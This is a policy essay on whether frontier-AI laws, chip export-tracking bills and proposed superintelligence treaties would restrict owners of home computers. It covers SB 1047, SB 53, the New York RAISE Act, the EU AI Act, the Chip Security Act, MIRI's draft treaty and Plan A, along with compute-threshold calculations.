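SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out computing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, already describes duties on "those providing the computing power". In the final version, the duties applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That equals 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on which of the chip's rated speeds one uses, so even the smallest such cluster would cost about $1 billion at Alexander's price.

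When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and judge whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would also have had to log the internet address and time of every access. The operator would have had to keep its records for seven years, and the Attorney General could have asked for them. It would also have needed a way to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

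This know-your-customer rule, which includes a shutdown requirement, is the part of the bill that most resembles what Doctorow feared. It covered rented computers in very large data centers, not machines that people own. However, the bill set no time limit on "sufficient to train a covered model", and almost any rented cluster would be sufficient if it ran for a century. A court would probably not have read the phrase that way, but a cautious cloud company might have questioned far more customers than the legislature intended.

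The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models. This worried people who publish open-weight models, because they can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The final bill limited a "full shutdown" to training runs and models "controlled by a developer", so it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill could still have affected home users indirectly. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it would cause critical harm. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block it, but an open-weight developer can't, so a cautious company might have decided not to release its weights, though no one knows how many would have done so.

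### What California and New York passed instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, contains no customer checks or shutdown requirement. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when releasing it, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only these large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

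Publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has the same duties as a closed one. People who download the model have no such duties. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a published frontier model on two gaming graphics cards does not become a frontier developer. Although the 10²⁶ figure includes the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and the hobbyist has used very little.

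A state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency make them. The legislature openly acknowledged, years in advance, that it might need to extend the law. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is the best textual evidence for the Abundance Institute's worry, and it appears in a milder law than the one the institute's writers were criticizing.

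New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The bill passed in 2025 was broader and covered some models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. She signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

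The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost large developers $3 million each. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the closest either law comes to requiring a license. Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

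One sloppily written clause in the act penalizes "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing the statement, and the act never defines "large frontier model". The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, because the clause punishes only a failure to file "as required by this section" and the section requires no one else to file. Without that limit, the clause could describe a hobbyist in Brooklyn running a very big open-weight model.

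### The EU's lower threshold

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of these laws. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A developer who puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

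The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, so staying below 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't guarantee that a small developer is exempt.

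The European act could therefore apply to the university with 64 H100s. It doesn't apply if the university trains a model purely for research, but the lower set of duties probably does if the university then releases the model to the public. A free and open-source license removes the duties to provide documentation and to give information to other companies, but leaves the copyright policy and the data summary. (Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption.) The summary could be a nuisance for a small team that scraped much of its text from the web, but it doesn't restrict owning computers.

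People who modify a model become responsible for it as its developer only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the limit for modifying it is about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of the limit and about 17 hours of work on the gaming card.

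The Commission first proposed a general-purpose threshold of 10²², which the university could have crossed in less than five days. It raised the threshold to 10²³ after consulting developers and others. The increase followed complaints, as it had with the export limits on fast computers. But the new threshold is set only in a guidance document, and the Commission could lower it without a vote.

The EU amended the act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27. It mainly postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The duties on general-purpose models had been in force since August 2025, and *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an independent guide to the act, notes that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

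### The 18-day block on Claude Fable

In June 2026 the US government cut people off from two AI models without using a FLOP threshold. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling the models for everyone because it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying.

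The order came as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

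Both grounds were strained. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as exporting it, contrary to the department's position since 2009. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets back an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, a process called distillation.

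No court settled the matter. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26. It withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

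A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has a stake in this finding, but it did name the models it tested. To end the dispute, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

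This repeated the PGP problem for Americans, who also lost access under a rule aimed at foreigners. It was a clear case of collateral restriction, but it was brief and affected a service in a data center, not what people could run on their own computers. EFF-Austin's warning about centralization fits the episode better than Doctorow's warning about locked-down machines, because one letter to one company, Anthropic, was enough to shut off a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

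### Running an open-weight model at home

The government could not have done this to a model that people had already downloaded. Open-weight models therefore appeal to anyone who was annoyed in June, and a government worried about such a model has to act before the developer publishes it.

The laws in this section leave home users free to download, run and fine-tune open-weight models, and the EU act expressly exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The laws affect the developers of those models to different degrees. By the same rule of six, training DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold and far below the American ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's higher threshold but still below California's and New York's. Newer models are often larger. An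 open-weight developer that came under either state's law would first have to publish a report.

Neither the abandoned US control on model weights nor China's draft export list covers models already published. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a person running a model privately. Plan A would ban new open-weight models, but it is only a proposal.

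American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter like the one about Fable would have little legal force against published weights. A letter that reached a developer the week before publication could matter more. The Commerce Department has claimed the power to require a license for a named model overnight. The lawsuit ended without a ruling, so nobody knows whether a court would let the department use that power to stop a release.

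## Would security features required in AI chips take control away from owners?

Once an AI chip has left the United States, officials have few ways to find out where it ends up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in late 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China despite export restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where chips are. Critics worry that officials could later use this location feature to watch or disable the chips.

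An amended version offered in June 2026 would take little control away from foreign owners and none from American owners. A seller could comply by having people count the chips. The first draft would have taken away considerably more control.

### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on every exported chip in certain export classes. It also ordered a study of further features, including "workload verification methods" (ways to check what a chip is computing) and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study could consider features that served any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate, and the department would have had to require the ones it approved.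 Because later features didn't need to have anything to do with smuggling, the bill left a lot of room for scope creep.

In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a milder version for the annual defense bill:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement for exported chips | Location checks, within 180 days | Any approved way to detect illegal diversion, within one year |
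| Gaming cards | Covered if fast enough | Excluded |
| Chips kept in the United States | Not covered | Not covered |
| Further features | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Who must supply information for a register of exported chips | Holders of export licenses or other authorizations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping them |
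| Waiver | None | Possible if the rule unduly burdens US competitiveness |

The June version lists several ways to comply. Auditors could visit the buyer and count the chips. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could certify that none are missing. The chips could also respond to location signals. The department could approve other methods, and it could require different methods from different countries and companies.

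Some supporters think the bill has become too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complained that the deadline for basic checks had grown from 180 days in the first draft to a year in the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumed that industry pressure was responsible. The June text softened the bill further by letting the department decide whether companies must report any chip that fails its check, which the March text had required.

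The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8, 2026. Techkoll reports that it includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it on December 9, and both chambers still had to hold final votes, so it was not yet law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the export controls' sudden progress to bipartisan criticism of Huang. An earlier version of the defense bill passed the House by only 216 to 212, but Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. The negotiators may have changed the June wording, and some of its protections depend on a single phrase.

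### Gaming cards and chips kept in the United States

The first draft didn't mention gaming cards, but it covered some of them. It applied to chips in the export class 3A090 and a few related classes, and the RTX 4090 is over the performance limit for that class. By the same formula, Nvidia's figures give its successor, the RTX 5090, a rating of about 6,700, against a limit of 4,800.

The requirement also applied to exports to every foreign country, including allies. Nvidia would have had to equip a 4090 with a location check before selling it to a gamer in Germany. Read literally, the rule also covered a second-hand sale between two Germans, because export law treats a change of user within a foreign country as a transfer. It would have restricted a large number of people who, like these gamers, have nothing to do with chip smuggling to China.

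The June version excludes ordinary central processors, as well as chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also requires the Secretary to keep revising the list of covered products so that only data-center products stay on it. This power is unusual because, on a plain reading, it can only narrow the rule. The exclusion depends partly on how the manufacturer describes the product, which is the same weakness IAPS found in the chip export rules.

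The requirements in both versions apply only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so neither covers a chip that stays in the United States. The June version adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. An American could therefore buy an H100, move it from Texas to Ohio and sell it without notifying anyone.

American buyers might still get a location check if it is part of the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, because Nvidia may find it easier to ship the same firmware everywhere than to maintain two versions. Many Americans ended up with export-grade browsers in the 1990s for the same reason. Those browsers' 40-bit encryption keys were weak wherever people used them, but a location check does nothing unless someone contacts the chip. Making the check compulsory for Americans would take another law.

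### How a location check works

The electronic option in the June amendment is "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A landmark server is a computer in a known place. It sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, so the signature shows which chip answered. The server also measures how long the reply took.

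No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go out and come back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The real distance is probably under 1,000, because light moves about a third slower in optical fiber. If the server timing the reply is in Singapore, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 1,900 kilometers away.

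A slow reply reveals much less. A 30-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometers of the server, a range that includes both Singapore and Shanghai, and a busy network may have caused the delay. A failed check therefore justifies asking questions but doesn't prove smuggling, and the June text allows companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure. Checks from several servers narrow the area, but the method is better at telling distant countries apart than at determining which side of a border a chip is on.

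Each check shows the server's operator that a particular chip was on and connected at a particular time, roughly how far away it was, and which internet address it answered from, but not what it was computing. Little of this is secret for a data center, but it would be more personal for a gaming card, because an internet provider can usually match an address to a household, and frequent checks would show when somebody was using the computer. Excluding gaming cards therefore protects their owners' privacy as well as their convenience.

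Both versions would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip that Americans export. This register may reveal more than the signals do, and the department could compile it from audits and sales records even if no chip responded to a signal.

### Four powers over a chip

People often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" for any feature that lets an outsider do something with a chip. The terms cover at least four different powers, and some take much more control from the owner than others.

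Checking a chip's location doesn't restrict which programs its owner can run. A foreign university that buys H100s under this rule can still train whatever it likes on them. The owner does lose some privacy, and the June version of the bill would let the department require that tampering with the check be reported to the government, but the chip would keep working.

A chip that reports on the computations it runs could reveal far more. It might only count operations, so that an inspector could estimate the size of a training run, or it might identify the program or copy some of the data. The first draft ordered a study of such methods. The June version drops the phrase "workload verification" but still requires the department to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, so the department could revive the idea without a vote in Congress.

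A limit on what a chip can do is different because it can work without reporting anything to anyone. Examples include the throttle that Ma and Forzani simulated and a cap on how many chips can work together. Geofencing, which lets a chip work only in approved places, combines a limit with a location check. The owner of a chip with such a limit has a computer that won't run some jobs, which is what Doctorow warned about.

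Switching a chip off remotely takes away all of the owner's control at once, although it need not reveal anything about the owner's work. Plan A provides for mutual shutdown between governments, but neither version of the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch. The Act's first draft came close by ordering a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which could have covered limiting or completely disabling them.

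The June version addresses kill switches and geofencing by name. Nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require features that hinder what a chip can do. This wording means the Secretary has no duty to require such features, but it doesn't prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

The basic requirement probably doesn't let the Secretary demand a kill switch, since a kill switch doesn't verify where a chip is. A kill switch mandate is more likely to come through the later "enhanced" features, because the department would study preventing unauthorized use, among other things, for them. The department would first have to consult the public and report to Congress, and it would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Replacing "construed to direct" with "construed to authorize" would protect chip owners much better.

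### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had one.

Nvidia responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips have any of these and argues that they never should. Its graphics processors are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so the company argues that a remote off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

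Nvidia's statement is mostly about remote shutdown, despite the word "spyware" in its title. It doesn't specifically discuss location checks, the only thing the first draft would have required immediately. Some people defend chip controls by comparing them to the features that let owners find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and controlled by the user. A location check that the government requires as a condition of sale doesn't meet that standard, however little it reveals, and neither does an audit, even though it puts nothing in the chip.

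The Chinese government wants customers for Chinese chips, so it has its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia. The summons is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary buyers fear, but it does show that an American tracking proposal can hurt sales before Congress has voted on it. The Chinese government has continued to object, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covers its reaction when the three chip bills moved into the defense bill in July 2026.

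The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, has raised the concern that a flaw in a required feature would also endanger Americans. That would be serious if every chip had the same firmware. The 2015 attacks on export-grade encryption are a good precedent, since they exposed many Americans too. But the danger depends on what the feature can do. A flaw in a location check might reveal where the chip is or, if the code was badly written, give an attacker a way into the firmware, while a flaw in a kill switch could let an attacker turn the machine off.

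Chipmakers also doubted that the requirements would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

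Nvidia never put this in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions, so the only evidence is the word of Foster, who supports the bill. Foster's account is plausible, because measuring a reply time is not difficult. The association may still be right that nobody has tested such a system on every exported chip, with uncooperative customers, but its objection matters less now that sellers could use audits instead. Foster's account is also only about whether the system is feasible, so it doesn't answer Nvidia's public argument that kill switches are dangerous.

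### Does the comparison with Clipper hold?

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, the government's failed attempt to keep spare keys to encrypted telephones, as proof that built-in access is a mistake. The company gets the history slightly wrong when it describes flaws that let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The flaw Matt Blaze published let users keep the government out of their own calls, but it didn't let strangers listen in. Clipper is therefore better evidence that such schemes fail the government than that they harm users, and export-grade encryption would have been a stronger example for Nvidia.

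The comparison with Clipper is weak for location checks. Clipper was designed to give the police the content of private conversations, whereas a location reply contains none of the owner's data. Both could lose foreign customers, who may prefer products that aren't under US government control. The June version allows for this by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if too many foreign chips without such features are on the market. There is also less pressure to extend location checks to everyone. The FBI's experts concluded in 1993 that access to encryption would work only if every product allowed it, but a location check can help against smuggling even if no gaming card or American data center has one.

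The comparison with Clipper fits best for chips that report on their work. An outsider could see into private activity, and the owner would have to trust that the outsider looked only when the rules allowed it. A hospital training a model on patient records would have much the same objection as a caller with a Clipper telephone. The comparison is weaker for chips that report only a count of operations, which would be far less intrusive.

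Clipper is a poor precedent for limits on what a chip can do, because it did not restrict what people could say on the phone. Nvidia's own limiter on cryptocurrency mining is a closer one. It slowed a lawful use of cards that customers had paid for, although Nvidia had announced the limit and no outsider could trigger it remotely. The limiter shows that Nvidia has not always held that owners alone should decide how their graphics cards perform.

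A kill switch would be more dangerous than Clipper. Someone who stole Clipper's keys would still have had to tap each call to learn anything, and the telephones would have kept working. Control of a kill switch would let an attacker stop a great many machines at once, including some that people's lives depend on. Nvidia is right to warn about a single point of failure, whatever its motives.

### Looser export limits, or more features?

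For buyers, the best argument for tracking is that it might replace stricter rules. A government that can't tell where chips go may block sales to any country with a smuggling problem, which would cut off honest companies there. Huizenga included a statement in the first draft that the checks could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June version, the department would recommend where it could relax controls on chips that have the checks.

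Neither version requires anyone to relax export limits. The government sometimes loosens them for a trusted partner, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. But Congress put the Chip Security Act in the same package as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten limits on sales to China. Tracking might help buyers in Malaysia but almost certainly not those in China.

Checking a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it remotely. If a Malaysian data center rents its chips to a Chinese company over the internet, the chips stay where they should be, so landmark servers can't detect the rental. The November 2026 export rule restricts large rentals of this kind. To stop them, a government needs to know who is using the chips and perhaps what for, which moves beyond locating chips toward reporting on their work. The June amendment already calls for the department to look for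 ways to verify whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, as well as whether someone has moved it.

This could become a necessary extension, but it doesn't have to involve the chip. The November rule relies on data-center operators to identify their customers, and officials may decide that this is enough. Customer records raise privacy problems of their own, but they don't let anyone outside the data center slow a chip or turn it off.

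The government could use the register for a new purpose even if the chips never gain another feature. Rehman wants to require the department to keep the register, partly because the records "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman is a blogger, not one of the bill's sponsors, and makes the suggestion openly. But this use would still be scope creep, since Congress would have approved the register to catch smugglers. The register would also provide only part of what an AI treaty needs, because it would leave out every chip in the United States.

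## Would halting or slowing superintelligence require limits on home computers?

Some people who want to halt or slow superintelligence say openly that governments might one day have to limit consumer hardware. A pause of a few years would probably not require such limits, but a pause of several decades probably would, because ordinary computers keep getting faster and researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power.

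The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would ban both large training runs and research that makes smaller runs more powerful. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI advance slowly under American and Chinese supervision. In April 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, went further and called for dismantling the supply chain that produces AI chips.

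### The draft treaty

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full draft from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban. In the table, one gaming card supplies about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, assuming it is switched off some of the time.

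| Activity | Limit | Gaming cards that would reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training without approval | 10²² FLOP | 5 |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | 50 |
| Training a new model, even with approval | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 |

Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to hand over all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an official list. Typical hobby projects use far less compute. The fine-tuning example from the section on training laws uses 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the threshold.

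People could keep using current AI. But some of the open-weight models they run at home already exceed the ban's threshold for training compute, so developers could not train new models on that scale. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The drafters chose this number partly because individuals very rarely own that many. Two months earlier, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had suggested a lower limit of eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, so keeping nine in a garage without international monitoring would be illegal. Eight H100s fill one server and cost about $320,000 at Alexander's price. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, describes its text as a preliminary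 sketch and adds, "We are not policy experts".

Few households come near either number, but the treaty's definitions could cause trouble for some ordinary users. The draft counts graphics processors as AI chips and treats them as one cluster if they are in the same place or work on a job together over a network. It borrows a formula from export controls under which 38 RTX 5090s exceed the limit, so a gaming café with one of these cards in each of 38 machines would need monitoring. Read literally, the rule would also prohibit Folding@home, in which volunteers' home computers simulate proteins together, because their graphics cards add up to far more than 16 H100s. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory might cover three of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio desktops, which came with up to 512 gigabytes each.

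The drafters almost certainly don't want to ban protein research or gaming cafés, and they leave the definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could exempt both. But one contributor expects the controls to cover desktop graphics cards sold for AI work, because some are at least a third as fast as data-center chips. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the numerical limits immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change would need approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

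### Why the treaty restricts research

AI improves through more computing and through better methods, so a limit on computing alone would not stop improvements in methods. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

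They call research bans "normally a bad idea" and defend this one partly as a way to protect home computers. If methods kept improving at the historical rate, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

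So the treaty restricts research to avoid having to extend its limits to consumer hardware. It would still limit what some people do with a computer, since a programmer with one laptop and a new training method might break the law by testing it. This resembles the problem of PGP, the encryption program that Phil Zimmermann wrote on his own. Inspectors would find it harder to learn what a programmer has worked out at home than to count chips.

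### How fast could a home computer catch up?

Suppose that training a model with some fixed ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. After t years, the training takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Let C₀ be 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A gaming card that supplies 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a year would need 5,000 years. It could finish in one year once gᵗ reached 5,000:

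t = log 5,000 / log g

For g = 3, this takes 7.8 years. For g = 10, it takes 3.7 years. Gaming cards also improve, and if their speed doubles every two years, the wait is shorter:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until one card is enough, if cards stay the same | If cards double in speed every two years |
|---|---|---|
| g = 10 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| g = 3 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| g = 1.12 (a tenth of the pace of g = 3) | 78 | 19 |
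| g = 1 (no improvement) | Never | 25 |

If a model takes 100 times as much computing today, the first column increases by about four years at g = 3 and two years at g = 10.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The tenfold rate only illustrates what could happen if progress sped up, for instance because AI systems took over much of the research.

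Progress also comes in sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A commenter in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that new designs that need far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring, but a treaty meant to last for decades would have to withstand even rare jumps.

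The same arithmetic applies to the treaty's chip limit. If g = 3, then three years from now 16 H100s could do what 432 can do today. To keep the same level of safety, the limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and it would reach a single RTX 5090 after about three years and four months. If g = 10, it would reach that point after about 19 months.

### What the calculation leaves out

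Memory also limits what a card can train. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so even a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, four times what the best gaming card has. Programmers can move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but this slows training. The better methods would have to use less memory as well as fewer operations.

Cards in different homes would also have to exchange results over connections about 30,000 times slower than those between AI chips in a server. This is a serious obstacle for volunteers but much less of one for a company that fills a warehouse with gaming cards. IAPS estimated that a determined Chinese effort to stockpile such cards could quickly replicate GPT-4.

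The formula describes a fixed ability, but the best models keep improving. If a home computer could train GPT-4 in 2034, the resulting model would be far behind the best models of that year. That gap is reassuring if the danger comes from having better AI than everyone else, but not if the danger is that somebody builds a superintelligence or a biological weapon, because the first machine able to do that stays dangerous after better ones exist.

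Perhaps the most important omission is that g depends on policy. Companies find better methods partly by running large experiments, so a limit on computing also slows research. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, gives a best guess that cutting computing power to a tenth would make an AI-driven burst of progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now.

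A successful halt might therefore move the world from the second row of the table to the third, which would gain a lot of time. But the last column shows that faster cards would be enough within 25 years, even if nobody found a better method. The treaty's drafters want a halt that could last decades. If it did, governments would eventually have to slow consumer hardware too, or accept that people could train today's large models at home. GPT-4 isn't dangerous enough to make this a hard choice, but a more capable model might be. Each hundredfold increase in the computing needed to train it would delay the choice by only 10 to 13 years.

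### What Plan A would do about phones and laptops

Plan A deals with this problem mainly by trying to solve the central safety problems within a decade or two, before it becomes urgent. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that once people can train dangerous AI on hardware a university might own, neither government can be sure that the other isn't hiding a few such machines. Preventing this altogether "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions".

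Until then, the plan concentrates on large owners. About 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), governments would begin with companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, governments would account for anyone who held more than about 2,800, which is 175 times the treaty's limit. A hobbyist would need about $18 million worth of chips to reach the 2,800 threshold.

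Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. As Alexander points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, not even the Chinese government could secretly use that many. The planners would consider limits on consumer hardware if production were on track to roughly double.

The estimate holds only for today's methods. At g = 3, the share needed for the same model would fall to about 0.1% within four years, or between 5 and 10 million machines. Criminals have already hijacked networks of that size, although slow connections would still make them hard to use for training. A trigger based only on production would not account for this change.

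The planners' answer is to slow the improvement of algorithms. One of them explains in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's list that Plan A deliberately expands computing power while heavily limiting new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. The post says that limits on algorithms might not work, and suggests a version of the plan that relies more on limiting computing, which would be easier to enforce.

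If consumer production did approach the trigger, governments would have two remedies. Under one, cap-and-trade, they would set a total for the year and issue permits that manufacturers could buy and sell. Customers would pay more for a laptop, but Alexander emphasizes that they wouldn't need a license, and nobody would take away a laptop they already owned. The higher price would be a real burden, especially for people who can barely afford a computer now, but the system would not reveal what anyone did with their machine.

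Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could then cap only the old chips and leave production of the new ones unlimited. Engineers may or may not be able to do this without impairing other programs, as the experiments with selective slowing showed. Alexander doesn't mention that even a perfect version would prevent people from fine-tuning open-weight models on new home computers, since fine-tuning is a form of training.

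Plan A announces these limits in advance, though they are conditional. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, pointed out to another reader that the plan "specifically speculates" about restrictions if consumer demand grows rapidly. Critics who call the limits a possible result of Plan A are therefore describing it accurately.

### Are AI chips like controlled drugs?

In comparing chip rules with those on controlled substances, Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels, while the rules on Xanax cause plenty of aggravation but no police raids on ordinary homes. Alexander expects chip rules to resemble the rules on Xanax, since even fewer factories make AI chips than make Xanax, and bigger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from about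 the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th.

This seems right as long as the dangerous work needs special chips. It would become less convincing if ordinary computers could do it, because authorities would then face millions of possible producers, as they do with illegal drugs.

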